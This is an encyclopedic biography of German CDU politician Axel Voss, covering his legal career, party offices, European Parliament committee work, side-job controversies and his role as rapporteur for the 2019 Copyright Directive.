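# Axel Voss: career of a German CDU lawyer and Member of the European Parliament

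## Legal training, early work and the CDU in Bonn

Axel Voss is a German lawyer and politician in the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's large centre-right party. He has sat in the European Parliament since July 2009 and became widely known for steering the EU's Copyright Directive through Parliament in 2019. Before his election he spent about fifteen years in and around Bonn, working as a lawyer, advising the public for the European Commission, teaching, and rising through the local party.

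Voss's most important current post is on Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), where he is a full member and the coordinator for the European People's Party Group (EPP Group). He is also a substitute on two other committees, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE). *Axel Voss*, the EPP Group's online profile of him, listed these posts in July 2026, and they match a map of members from the CDU/CSU-Gruppe im Europäischen Parlament (2025), the German contingent within the EPP Group. The profile also lists him on the delegation for relations with Australia and New Zealand and in two intergroups (informal cross-party circles of members), on small and medium-sized enterprises and on children's rights.

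### Committees, rapporteurs and coordinators

The European Parliament has 720 members from 27 countries, who sit by political outlook rather than nationality. The EPP Group, which CDU members join, is the largest group. Some twenty standing committees do the detailed work on laws. Full members of a committee speak, propose changes and vote. Substitutes vote only in place of an absent full member, but they can also speak, propose changes and take charge of a file. This matters a good deal for Voss because he is only a substitute on the civil liberties and internal market committees, which handle much of the EU's digital legislation.

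When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, the responsible committee in Parliament appoints one member as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts the committee's report, which for a proposed law consists mainly of amendments, seeks a majority for it and later leads Parliament's negotiators in talks with the national governments. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates for that group. Short biographies of Voss often fail to distinguish the two roles. *Axel Voss*, a profile from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls him "(shadow-)rapporteur" for a series of laws. *Axel Voss*, a profile from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, distinguishes the roles more clearly, describing him as rapporteur "for his group" on air passenger data and data protection, and as Parliament's rapporteur only on copyright.

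The group coordinators largely decide who becomes rapporteur. A coordinator is a political group's lead member in a committee, speaks for the group there and agrees with the other coordinators which group takes which report. Most committees use a points system for this. Larger groups get more points, and each coordinator has to judge which reports to use them on. A coordinator is less visible than a rapporteur but is involved in everything the committee handles.

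In an own-initiative report, Parliament states a position on a subject of its choosing or asks the Commission to propose a law, rather than responding to a law already proposed. The report itself does not make law. If Parliament formally requests a proposal, the Commission may decline but must give reasons.

### Law studies and the two state examinations

Voss was born in Hamelin, Lower Saxony, on 7 April 1963. He began studying law in 1983 and attended universities in Trier, Munich and Freiburg. His own *Curriculum Vitae*, dated April 2019, is the fullest account of these years and dates each stage, including a stay at a language school in Paris in 1987. *Axel Voss*, a page on the lobbying wiki Powerbase, instead lists Paris as a fourth university where he studied law. Voss's version is more modest and probably correct.

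Voss passed the first state examination in law in 1990, with a specialisation in European and international law. German law students of his generation finished with this examination, run by the justice authorities of the federal states, rather than with a bachelor's or master's degree from a university. It consists of long written papers and an oral, mostly on civil, criminal and public law. The specialisation was an elective within this general examination, so he trained as a generalist with an interest in European law.

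To qualify as a lawyer in Germany, candidates who have passed the first examination must complete a period of practical training, the *Referendariat*, and pass a second examination. Before starting this training, Voss worked in New York in 1990 and 1991 as an assistant at the UN Department of Technical Co-operation for Development, the part of the UN Secretariat that then supported technical assistance projects in developing countries. His CV gives his job title but does not describe his tasks.

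From 1991 to 1994 Voss was a trainee at the higher regional court in Koblenz, which his CV translates as "Provincial High Court and Court of Appeal". The court acts as the training authority for its area, and trainees rotate through civil and criminal justice, a public authority and a law firm rather than spending the whole time at the court itself. They draft judgments, appear for the prosecution in minor cases and write pleadings under supervision. Powerbase places him in the court's "district", which fits this arrangement better than the CV's wording.

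He passed the second state examination in 1994, eleven years after starting university, this time specialising in European law and international relations. Passing it confers what German law calls the qualification for judicial office, which judges, public prosecutors and lawyers in private practice all need. It is also a usual way into the senior civil service. Holders who want to represent clients apply for admission to the bar, and Voss has worked as a lawyer since 1994.

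### Lawyer, adviser and lecturer

Voss began three overlapping lines of work in 1994. The first was legal practice, which his CV lists from 1994 to the present without a firm or field of law, so it is unclear how much time he spent on it or what kind of clients he had. In March 2012 he filed a declaration of financial interests with Parliament, which Powerbase reproduces, covering his occupations in the three years before he took office. He placed his legal work in the income band then set at €1,001 to €5,000 a month and his university teaching in the band of €500 to €1,000. The law was therefore his better-paid occupation just before his election, and the teaching was almost certainly part-time. He stayed in the profession after his election, and in 2021 he began working with Bietmann, a law firm in Cologne, alongside his seat.

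In 1994 and 1995 Voss also had a smaller job as project manager and editor of a television documentary for the Munich company CineDokumentFilm. Its subject was the European principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU should act only where the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. The principle had become part of general EU law only in November 1993, with the Maastricht Treaty.

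Voss's most substantial early post was as a citizens' adviser at the European Commission's office in Bonn, from 1994 to 2000. Bonn was also the seat of the German parliament and government until they moved to Berlin in 1999. The EPP Group translates his job as "Legal Advice Officer" in a "Citizens Advice Bureau", which is clearer than the EDPS's term, "civil advisor". Both terms suggest a lawyer who answered questions from the public about their rights under European law. In the 1990s, such services typically dealt with residence in another member state, the recognition of foreign qualifications and social security for people who worked across a border. No detailed account of his caseload is available. The post was advisory and did not involve drafting EU law.

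In 2000 he moved into teaching as a lecturer in European affairs at the RheinAhrCampus in Remagen, a town on the Rhine south of Bonn. The campus belongs to the University of Applied Sciences in Koblenz and has departments of business and technology, but not law. His students were probably future managers and engineers, although his published biographies do not describe the courses.

Voss probably stopped teaching in 2009, though some other biographies give 2008. Voss himself, Bruegel and the EPP Group all give 2009, and the EDPS counts nine years of teaching, which implies the same end date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because profiles like these usually draw on text from the member's own office. But Voss also entered Parliament in 2009, which would explain why he stopped teaching.

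### The party in Bonn and the Middle Rhine

Voss is usually said to have joined the CDU in 1996. His CV lists his party offices but not when he joined, and no first-hand record has turned up. If the year is right, he joined in his early thirties, after his training and while he worked at the Commission office. That is fairly late for a German career politician, as many come up through a party's youth wing.

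Voss's first public role in Bonn was on the city's Committee on International Relations and Local Agenda, where he served from 2000 to 2009. "Local Agenda" refers to the sustainable development programmes that towns drew up after the UN's 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro. International relations mattered to Bonn in those years because the city was losing its role as capital and trying to attract UN agencies instead. His CV does not mention a seat on the city council, but councils in North Rhine-Westphalia, Bonn's state, can appoint other residents to their committees, and this may be how he joined.

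English biographies use the word "district" for two different levels of the CDU. The federal statute of the CDU (2024) provides for state associations, county associations and, below them, associations for towns, municipalities or city districts. CDU Bonn is a county association (*Kreisverband*), because a large city counts as a county of its own. Under the 1960 statute of the CDU, the county association was the smallest unit with its own rules and accounts. It decided whom to admit or expel and managed members' subscriptions.

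Voss chaired CDU Bonn from December 2004 to December 2009, according to Bruegel. The city, with around 300,000 people, had Social Democratic mayors throughout that period. His last months as chair overlapped with his first months in the European Parliament. When he left the Bonn post, he had been vice-chair of CDU Middle Rhine, one level higher in the party, since 2005. He became its chair in October 2011.

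CDU Middle Rhine is a district association (*Bezirksverband*), a tier set by the party's state rules. The Bundesparteigericht der CDU (1996), the party's federal court of arbitration, had to describe this structure in a dispute over who could attend board meetings. The member who brought the case belonged to a local association within a town association, which was part of a county association. The state party's statute joined that county with others to form a district. North Rhine-Westphalia has had eight such districts since the party merged its Rhineland and Westphalian branches in 1986, according to *Namen und Daten aus sechs Jahrzehnten Parteiarbeit*, a directory of CDU office-holders (Schreiner, 2012).

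A district association therefore works mainly with other party bodies, much less with individual members. It helps neighbouring county associations agree on common positions and represents the region within a very large state party. This matters most when the state party draws up its lists of candidates. Voss himself was elected from such a list in 2024, in fifth place for North Rhine-Westphalia, according to *Elected candidates 'V'*, the register of the Bundeswahlleiterin (federal returning officer). A district chair is well placed to bargain over list places, though it is difficult to judge from outside how far the office helped him.

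Middle Rhine is also the name of the area he looks after as a member of Parliament, which covers Cologne, Bonn, Leverkusen and the counties of Rhein-Sieg and Rhein-Erft. His CV calls this his "electoral district", though Germany has no local constituencies in European elections. The CDU's members divide the work by area among themselves. His office for the area is in Bonn.

Alongside his party posts, Voss has chaired the Bonn/Rhein-Sieg branch of Europa-Union, a cross-party association that campaigns for a federal Europe, since December 2010. He also belongs to the CDU's associations for small businesses and for local politics, and to cnetz, an internet policy group close to the party.

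It is unclear whether Voss still chairs CDU Middle Rhine in late 2026. He listed the office as current in April 2019, and an EDPS profile also lists it as current. That profile must date from between 2022 and mid-2024, because it places his work on the special committee on AI between 2020 and 2022 and treats the AI Act, adopted in mid-2024, as unfinished. The EPP Group still listed him as chair in July 2026, but the same paragraph says he has chaired CDU Bonn "since 2004" and, three sentences later, that he left that office in 2009. The text has clearly been added to over time, so it does not establish who holds the Middle Rhine post today. His chairmanship is reasonably well documented up to the period from 2022 to 2024, and there is no sign of a successor since.

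## Elections and offices in the European Parliament

Voss won a seat in the European Parliament in June 2009 and kept it in 2014, 2019 and 2024. During his first term he worked mainly on data protection and policing. He moved to the Committee on Legal Affairs as a full member in 2014 and has led the EPP Group on that committee since 2017.

### How a CDU candidate wins a seat

In Germany's elections to the European Parliament, each voter casts one vote for a party. The lists are closed, so voters cannot change the order of the candidates. Most parties put forward a single list for the whole country. The CDU has a separate list in every state except Bavaria, where its sister party, the CSU, stands instead. Party delegates in each state choose the candidates and their order by secret ballot.

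Election officials first add up the votes for all the CDU's state lists to work out how many seats the party has won nationally. They then divide those seats among the states according to the votes each list received. If North Rhine-Westphalia's list wins six seats, its first six candidates enter Parliament. Candidates near the top are safe in almost any year, but the chances of those further down depend on the party's national result and on how many CDU voters turn out in the state compared with the rest of the country.

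Voss was fifth on his party's list in 2024, three places below his colleague Sabine Verheyen, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin. A high place mattered more by then because the CDU had lost about a third of its seats since Voss arrived. It won 34 seats with 30.7% of the national vote in 2009, 29 with 30.0% in 2014, 23 with 22.6% in 2019, and 23 again with 23.7% in 2024.

Voters in Cologne and in Münster, at the other end of the state, had the same CDU list, and delegates gave Voss a place on it high enough to win a seat. The Middle Rhine area that he looks after does not affect the allocation of seats.

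### Committee posts and the role of coordinator

| Period | Committee | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | Civil liberties (LIBE) | Full member |
| Since 2014 | Civil liberties (LIBE) | Substitute |
| From 2012 | Special committee on organised crime, corruption and money laundering | Member |
| 2012–2014 | Legal affairs (JURI) | Substitute |
| Since 2014 | Legal affairs (JURI) | Full member |
| July 2014–January 2017 | Legal affairs (JURI) | Vice-chair |
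| Since 2017 | Legal affairs (JURI) | EPP coordinator |
| 2020–2022 | Special committee on AI (AIDA) | Member |
| Since 2024 | Internal market and consumer protection | Substitute |

Several biographies give the wrong dates for Voss's legal affairs posts. His CV and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* both give 2016 as the end of his time as vice-chair, but Parliament fills these posts for half a term at a time, and that half-term ran until January 2017. Bruegel lists him as the EPP Group's legal policy spokesman from 2014, which is three years too early and probably confuses the post with his arrival as a full member. "Spokesman", "speaker" and "coordinator" are all English names for the same job.

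Voss gained power by moving from vice-chair to coordinator, although the title sounds less senior. A vice-chair runs meetings when the chair is away and helps organise the committee's work, but has no say, as coordinators do, over who gets which report. Parliament's rules also let a committee delegate other decisions to its coordinators, except the adoption of reports, opinions or amendments. If the coordinators disagree, a decision needs the support of groups that together represent a large majority of the committee, so the coordinator of the largest group is hard to outvote. Vice-chairs may attend the coordinators' meetings by invitation, but only to advise. A coordinator also chooses their political group's shadow rapporteurs and prepares its position before votes.

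Delegation work is a smaller part of Voss's job. Delegations maintain contacts with parliaments outside the EU and do not make law. His 2019 CV lists him as vice-chair of the delegation for Australia and New Zealand.

### Data protection before and after the GDPR

In his first term, Voss dealt with migration, asylum, data protection and cross-border cooperation between police forces and courts, according to Bruegel. Data protection became his speciality. The EU's main law on the subject dated from 1995, and in November 2010 the Commission set out plans to replace it. Voss was rapporteur for Parliament's response, an own-initiative report that the full Parliament adopted in July 2011. In it, Parliament called for one high standard across the EU and for general data protection rules to cover police and judicial work, which the 1995 law had left out.

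The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The regulation requires companies and public bodies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the data that others hold about them. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, became rapporteur, and Voss was the shadow rapporteur for the EPP Group.

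Voss wanted the duties to depend more on risk, with less paperwork for small firms and more relief for clubs and private individuals. After the law passed in 2016, he complained that it gave clubs and individuals too little relief and left national governments too many exceptions, which weakened the single standard he had called for in his 2011 report. He later called consent the "death of privacy" and argued for technical safeguards instead.

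Albrecht and digital rights groups argued that data protection is a fundamental right that should not depend on a company's size. A firm with ten employees can run an app that tracks millions of people. Albrecht and the groups also feared that weaker consent rules would leave people with less control over their data, whatever safeguards a company promised. The argument about company size is a good objection to exemptions based on staff numbers, but a weaker one to lighter duties for a sports club that keeps a list of its members.

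The final law partly accommodated both sides. It requires a formal impact assessment only where the risk is likely to be high, and it exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping. The record-keeping exemption is narrow because it does not apply to organisations that regularly handle personal data, as almost all do. Despite the dispute, Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

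### Passenger records, Eurojust and digital contracts

Voss was more willing to let the state collect data for security. He was the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur on the directive on passenger name records, the information travellers give when booking a flight. The directive requires airlines to send these records for flights into and out of the EU to national police units, which keep them for five years and must mask the passenger's identity after six months.

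The civil liberties committee rejected the proposal in 2013, by 30 votes to 25. Governments pressed for it again after the terrorist attacks in Paris in January 2015, and Parliament passed it by 461 votes to 179 in April 2016, on the same day as the GDPR. Opponents objected that it placed millions of people who were not suspected of anything under surveillance. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but sharply limited how governments could use it.

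Voss still works on the subject. Since October 2024, he has been shadow rapporteur on an agreement to share passenger records with Canada, according to MP of the Week, an unofficial website that draws on Parliament's data.

Parliament held an inquiry into mass surveillance after the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence. In 2014, Voss asked Snowden why he had gone public, whether he had thought about the danger to innocent people, and whether he had links to Russian intelligence. Snowden replied in writing that no government had produced evidence of a single life put at risk. Voss did not defend the spying, and said that secret access to European data by other countries was illegal.

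Voss also worked on the reform of Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Some member states were setting up a European Public Prosecutor's Office to pursue fraud against the EU budget, while others stayed out. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2013/0256(COD)* lists 32 amendments he proposed to the reform. One, from September 2017, stated that Eurojust would remain fully responsible for the crimes on its list in countries outside the new office. Without a clear rule, prosecutors in those countries might not have known which body to turn to.

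Voss and Evelyne Gebhardt, a German Social Democrat, jointly led Parliament's work on the digital contracts directive, which the Commission had proposed in December 2015. It gives consumers the right to have a faulty app, download or online service repaired, to get a price reduction or to end the contract. It also covers many services for which people provide personal data instead of paying money. The EU's data protection supervisor had warned against treating data as a form of money, and the final text does not describe it as a price. Parliament approved the directive in March 2019, on the same day as the copyright law.

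### Paid work outside Parliament

Voss has taken on two paid jobs alongside his seat. In September 2021 he declared €1,001 to €5,000 a month for freelance work at Bietmann, a Cologne law firm. He also declared €500 to €1,000 a month for sitting on the data privacy advisory board of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and three other groups cited these figures in a complaint to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Schickler (2024) reported in Euronews that Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, later estimated his income from the two jobs at €54,000 a year. That is a little under half of a member's salary.

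Voss probably joined Deutsche Telekom's Data Privacy Advisory Board in early 2018. Azrak named him among its new members in *Deutsche Telekom restructures Data Privacy Advisory Board* and described the GDPR as a change still under way. The board advises management on products, services and new privacy laws. Its members at the time included professors, a trade unionist and a board member of a foundation with roots in the hacker scene, so it was not simply a lobbying body. But the company does lobby in Brussels, and declared spending more than €2 million on it for 2022. The company's current list of members, *Data Privacy Advisory Board*, still includes Voss and identifies him by his posts in Parliament.

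The 2023 complaint turned on the overlap with his political work. Bietmann's website placed Voss in its data protection and copyright teams and listed AI and supply chains among his areas of expertise. At the time he was writing the legal affairs committee's opinion on the AI Act and was a shadow rapporteur on a law about companies' responsibility for their supply chains. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners raised three specific points:

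- His AI opinion proposed a permanent observer's seat on the planned European AI Board for the president of a telecommunications standards institute. Deutsche Telekom is a member of the institute.
- His public record had shown two online meetings with Deutsche Telekom in August and November 2021. Both entries later disappeared.
- He had reported a meeting in Berlin about the supply chain law with B-Connect, a consultancy affiliated with Bietmann. After questions from journalists, the entry became a phone call.

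The first point is weak because Telekom is only one of the institute's hundreds of members. The changes to the meeting records are harder to dismiss, because the public depends on those records to see who has lobbied a member. The groups objected to Voss holding the jobs and the files at the same time. They did not accuse him of acting to benefit either firm and wrote that they had no evidence of it.

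Voss did not answer the groups before they sent the complaint. In May 2024 he replied to Schickler that his paid activities were "rarely connected to my role as MEP". When they were, he wrote, he commented on completed laws and how to interpret them, which he said was not a conflict of interest. This may well describe his legal work, but it is a less complete answer for the Telekom board, whose remit includes assessing new laws. Deutsche Telekom described the board's 2024 sessions as "a year dedicated to AI". Voss did not mention the missing meetings in the published reply.

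Parliament's rules allow both jobs. Members may hold any number of outside jobs and earn any amount from them, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2024) explained in *New parliament, old habits* for Transparency International EU. The main restriction is a ban on paid lobbying directly linked to EU decisions. She found that about three in four members declared outside work, and close to a third declared paid work.

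Members must also disclose conflicts of interest. The code in force in 2023 required them to do so before speaking, voting or becoming rapporteur, unless the conflict was already evident from their financial declaration. Voss had declared both employers, which gives him a reasonable defence. But his entry for Bietmann listed him only as a freelancer and gave no clients or subjects, so readers could not tell from it whether a particular file posed a conflict.

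Parliament does little to check such declarations. An advisory committee of members looks into alleged breaches, but only the president can impose a penalty, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs*. Parliament reformed its code in 2023, after a bribery scandal involving Qatar. The reform required more detail about outside jobs, but it also exempted members from declaring income from them below €5,000 a year. In *What jobs are MEPs doing on the side*, Transparency International EU called this exemption a step backwards and used Voss's Telekom post as an example of a conflict the rules still permit. The group wants Parliament to ban side jobs with organisations that try to influence EU policy.

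The complaint about Voss probably reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Complaint 2299/2023/MIK* (2024) deals with complaints about two unnamed members, and the same campaigners had written to Metsola about Voss and one other member in 2023. Metsola had refused to say whether she had passed the cases to the advisory committee, because publicity could harm members if the allegations proved unfounded. The Ombudsman closed the case in March 2024 because Parliament had since changed its rules, and made no finding on the side jobs.

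## Rapporteur for the Copyright Directive, 2017–2019

Voss led Parliament's work on the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market from June 2017 until Parliament adopted it in March 2019. The Commission had proposed the law in September 2016 to update rules from 2001, when neither YouTube nor Facebook existed. Much of the directive dealt with teaching, research and museums and caused little argument. The conflict was about one provision that gave press publishers a new right over online uses of their articles and another that made large platforms responsible for what their users upload.

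### Taking over the file

The legal affairs committee's first rapporteur for the directive was Therese Comodini Cachia, a Maltese member of the EPP Group, who left in June 2017 for a seat in Malta's parliament. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *Copyright dossier requires new European Parliament rapporteur* (2017) that Constance Le Grip, a French member, headed the list of possible successors but was busy with elections at home. The EPP Group announced Voss's appointment on 15 June in *Axel Voss appointed new Rapporteur for Copyright Directive* (2017), in which he promised rules that would not hinder new technology.

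As rapporteur, Voss could propose to change or delete any article, but he could not withdraw the Commission's proposal or replace it with a different law, and the national governments had to agree to any change. He also inherited a draft report, which the European Parliament's *Voting list* (2018) attributes to Comodini Cachia. It contained 72 amendments, and other members had added more than 900.

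Voss disagreed with Comodini Cachia about the press. She wanted to replace the new publishers' right with a legal presumption that a publisher represents its journalists, which would let a newspaper sue in its own name over a copied article. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called her approach reasonable in *Copyright Directive* (2017), though it wanted Parliament to delete the article on platforms.

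Voss had already tabled amendments on the publishers' right before he took over, according to Agence Europe's *Axel Voss is new rapporteur on copyright reform* (2017). That September, in *EU copyright law urgently needs reforming*, Voss (2017) objected to his predecessor's solution. He argued that journalists do not all hand over the same rights, so publishers struggle to establish what they can enforce. He also argued that her presumption would not cover snippets, the few words that a search engine shows under a link. The second objection was the more important one, because a snippet is often too short for ordinary copyright to protect.

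### The press publishers' right

Article 11 of the proposal became Article 15 of the directive. It lets press publishers demand a licence, and normally payment, when an online service such as a news aggregator reuses their articles. Opponents called it a "link tax", which was inaccurate because links remain free, as do "very short extracts". The Commission proposed that the right last 20 years. Parliament cut this to five, and the final directive set it at two.

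Germany and Spain had already tried similar laws. German publishers eventually gave Google free permission to avoid losing readers, and Google closed its news service in Spain. In March 2018 Voss proposed making the payment "inalienable", apparently in response to the German experience. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *DSM Watch* that this could stop publishers from granting free licences even if they wanted to. By September, Article 11 contained no such rule.

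Voss had his own doubts about the right. Hogan Lovells, citing a fellow member, quotes him as saying in February 2018 that it was "maybe not the best idea" but the only one available that made some progress. The campaign site leistungsschutzrecht.info used the remark against him in *Voss still ignores criticism and does not move an inch* (2018), and also listed open letters against the right from more than 100 members of Parliament, 25 research institutes and over 200 copyright experts. The site was not neutral, but academics did oppose the right, and the Commission's own research centre had questioned the economic case for it.

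### Liability for uploads

Article 13, later Article 17, applies to services such as YouTube that store and promote large amounts of material uploaded by users, for example a holiday video with a chart song as the soundtrack.

Before the directive, YouTube was generally not liable when a user uploaded a video containing a song without permission, as long as YouTube did not know about it. The record company had to find the video and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube then had to take it down, but another user could upload the same song an hour later, and the company had to start again. YouTube already ran a recognition system that let large rights holders block such videos or share the advertising money. Because YouTube did this voluntarily, musicians had a weak bargaining position when negotiating pay.

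Under Article 17, when a user uploads a video containing a copyrighted song, YouTube itself counts as making the song available to the public and needs permission. A licence lets the video stay up and also covers the user, provided the user is not acting commercially. Without a licence, YouTube is liable unless it can show that it made its best efforts to get one and to block songs that rights holders had identified to it. When a rights holder complains, YouTube must remove the video quickly and try to stop the song from reappearing. It must still allow quotation, criticism and parody, and a human must review complaints from users whose videos it has blocked.

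The article does not mention filters, but a platform that receives hundreds of hours of video every minute has no other practical way to find a particular song in a video before the public sees it.

### The votes of 2018 and 2019

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2018 | Committee adopts its position | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 July 2018 | Plenary refuses the negotiating mandate | 278 | 318 | 31 |
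| 12 September 2018 | Plenary adopts a revised position | 438 | 226 | 39 |
| Late February 2019 | Committee approves the deal with governments | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 26 March 2019 | Plenary adopts the directive | 348 | 274 | 36 |

The European Parliament's *Copyright* (2018) described the committee's vote in June 2018 as close. The publishers' right passed by an even narrower margin, 13 votes to 12, according to *JURI adopts articles 11 and 13 of the Copyright Directive* (2018) by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow.

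The committee also authorised Voss to start talks with the governments. A tenth of Parliament's members, then 76, could force a full-chamber vote on that decision. Felix Reda, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens and was their shadow rapporteur, led 84 members in forcing one. Three political groups joined them, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Parliament votes to reject controversial Copyright Directive proposal* (2018). Voss lost by 40 votes. In the European Parliament's *Parliament to review copyright rules in September* (2018), he regretted the result and said he would try to address people's concerns.

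In *IPA welcomes European Parliament copyright vote*, the International Publishers Association blamed the defeat on automated messages to members and linked the messages to big technology companies. Campaign tools may well have inflated the number of emails. But in the European Parliament's (2018) record of the July debate, a speaker also cited objections from a UN expert on free expression and from Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web. The speaker had just received a petition with almost a million signatures.

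### What Voss changed over the summer

In early September Voss circulated a new draft of Article 13 that dropped "appropriate and proportionate" measures, the wording that came closest to a duty to filter. Governments and the Commission would instead encourage platforms and rights holders to agree on good practice. Agence Europe's *Axel Voss removes reference to technical measures* describes a hostile reception. Reda objected that platforms would still be liable for everything their users uploaded, and so would have to filter it all or license every work in the world. Michał Boni, a Polish member of Voss's own group, said Voss had learned nothing from July. Jean-Marie Cavada, a French liberal who supported the reform, complained that authors would not get paid.

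The European Parliament (2018) text adopted on 12 September included several concessions:

- Small and micro firms no longer came under the rules on uploads.
- Staff, rather than software alone, had to review complaints about removed uploads.
- The guidance on good practice had to take special account of the need to avoid automated blocking.
- Links "accompanied by individual words" fell outside the publishers' right. The committee's version had mentioned only links.

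The exemption for small firms was the most substantial of these. Large platforms remained liable, and CREATe's *European Parliament adopts position on Copyright Directive* (2018) found most of the original language of both articles intact. Article 13 passed by 366 votes to 297, a much narrower margin than for the text as a whole. Voss predicted in the European Parliament's *Parliament adopts its position on digital copyright rules* that people would soon be "wondering what all the fuss was about".

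On the same day, Voss admitted that he had not known the text contained a new Article 12a, which gave organisers of sports events rights over recordings and broadcasts of them. The Swedish journalist Emanuel Karlsten had asked him whether this would stop spectators from filming a football match. "This was kind of a mistake", Voss replied, according to Breakit's *Copyright Directive confusion revealed*, adding that someone on the committee had put it in. The admission was embarrassing because keeping track of the text was a central part of his job. His assistant said the provision was aimed at betting companies, but Article 12a made no exception for spectators. Voss expected the governments and the Commission to reject it, and the final directive does not contain it.

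### The deal and the final vote

The negotiations with governments went slowly, and some of Voss's allies lost patience. In November 2018 Cavada and two other members criticised him in committee for organising a lunch with representatives of YouTube, a leading opponent of Article 13. Petitjean reports in *Copyright, negotiating team in Parliament on its knees* that Voss said he had to keep a cool head and talk to the people concerned. His defence was reasonable, and the criticism was odd because his other critics thought he listened only to publishers and record companies.

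The talks stalled in January 2019, when governments could not agree on how to treat small platforms. France and Germany settled on a narrow exception, and negotiators reached a deal on 13 February. Parliament had wanted to exempt all small firms, but the deal only lightened the duties of platforms less than three years old with an annual turnover below €10 million. Voss praised this protection for start-ups. According to the European Parliament's *Modernisation of European copyright rules*, the deal also added a general exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Voss returned to that subject in his 2026 report on copyright and generative AI.

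The committee approved the deal in late February. Evelyne Gebhardt, who had led the digital contracts directive with Voss, voted against it, as did Reda, according to CREATe's *JURI approves copyright reform text*.

On 26 March, Parliament first voted on whether to consider changes to the two disputed articles, and rejected the motion by 317 votes to 312. Thirteen members reportedly said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button following a late change to the voting order. CREATe's *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote* gives a corrected count of 319 to 314 in favour, but such corrections do not alter a result. Had the motion passed, opponents would still have needed a second majority to delete Article 13, and it is unclear whether they had one.

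Parliament then adopted the directive unchanged. Most of the EPP Group and the Social Democrats voted for it, while most Greens, the left and the more Eurosceptic groups voted against, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves copyright reform*. The governments approved it in April.

### The argument over filters

Voss argued that platforms earned large sums from music, films and journalism without fairly paying the people who made them. Supporters called this the "value gap". The old rules protected platforms from liability, so a musician who refused a poor offer could find the song on YouTube anyway. Making platforms liable was meant to give musicians more bargaining power. The argument is sound on that point, but it is unclear from it how much of any extra money would reach musicians rather than their record companies.

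Reda and the digital rights groups were mainly worried about users. A filter can recognise a song but cannot reliably tell whether a video copies it or makes fun of it. A platform that risks paying damages for each infringing upload it lets through, but little for blocking a lawful one, will tend to block too much. Reda collected similar warnings from 57 organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Reporters Without Borders, and from academics who thought the law would mainly serve powerful companies.

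On 23 March 2019, three days before the final vote, around 100,000 people demonstrated against the directive in cities across Europe, with the largest crowds in Germany. Many were teenagers and students who followed YouTube creators opposed to Article 13. The German-language Wikipedia had shut down for a day in protest, although the directive exempts non-commercial encyclopedias. The slogan "Nie mehr CDU" ("never again CDU") spread on social media, and Voss became the politician most associated with the law. The CDU promised to implement the directive in Germany without upload filters, so Voss was defending a text that his own party was trying to soften.

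Voss replied that memes, GIFs and snippets were "protected more than ever before". In his statement to the European Parliament after the vote, he added that these safeguards were not strictly necessary because the directive created no new rights for rights holders. But Article 15 did create a new right, the publishers' right he had campaigned for. He was more accurate about parody and quotation, which countries could previously choose whether to allow and now had to protect on these platforms. His opponents had the stronger argument about filters, since Voss himself had written in 2017 that platforms should check uploads for copyright infringements.

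### His reputation and the 2022 ruling

The directive made Voss far better known than most members of the European Parliament and unpopular with many young Germans, but he kept his seat in May 2019. It also made him something of a hero among rights holders. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, awarded him its pin of honour in May 2023, and its chief executive gave the speech, published as Heker (2023), *Laudatio Dr. Harald Heker*.

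Voss was still discussing the protests a year later in *'Avoid repeating GDPR mistakes with AI,' Axel Voss warns EU* (Kroet and Armangau, 2024). Asked for his proudest moment, he named the copyright majority, then said of younger people that "they all hate me", though probably less than before. He also maintained that "nothing major happened" to the internet. The worst predictions did not come true, as memes are still widespread, but it is much harder to count the lawful videos that platforms block by mistake.

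Poland had asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the central part of Article 17, arguing that it forced platforms to filter and so violated freedom of expression. The Court rejected the case on 26 April 2022, but agreed that platforms must in effect check uploads in advance, that the largest can only do this with automatic tools, and that this restricts free expression.

The Court accepted the restriction because of its safeguards. Rights holders must first supply the information needed to identify their works, and platforms do not have to block material if they would need to assess its legality themselves. Platforms may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. YouTube may therefore automatically block an exact copy of a song, but a parody that uses the same tune has to stay online.

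## Digital and AI legislation since 2019

After his re-election in May 2019, Voss moved from copyright to artificial intelligence. He led two of Parliament's early reports on AI, then negotiated the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for the EPP Group. In 2026 he returned to copyright with a report on generative AI, which produces text, images and music. He also continued to do a fair amount of legal work that had little to do with technology.

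### The 2020 manifesto and the resolution on AI liability

In January 2020 Voss published a manifesto on Europe's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to manage without depending on American or Chinese technology. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and he wanted more investment, easier data sharing and privacy rules that left more room for AI. The manifesto had no legal force, and the Commission published its own digital strategy a month later, so it is hard to credit Voss with later laws that share his aims. The manifesto is more useful as a guide to his own plans, because he later worked on several of its subjects.

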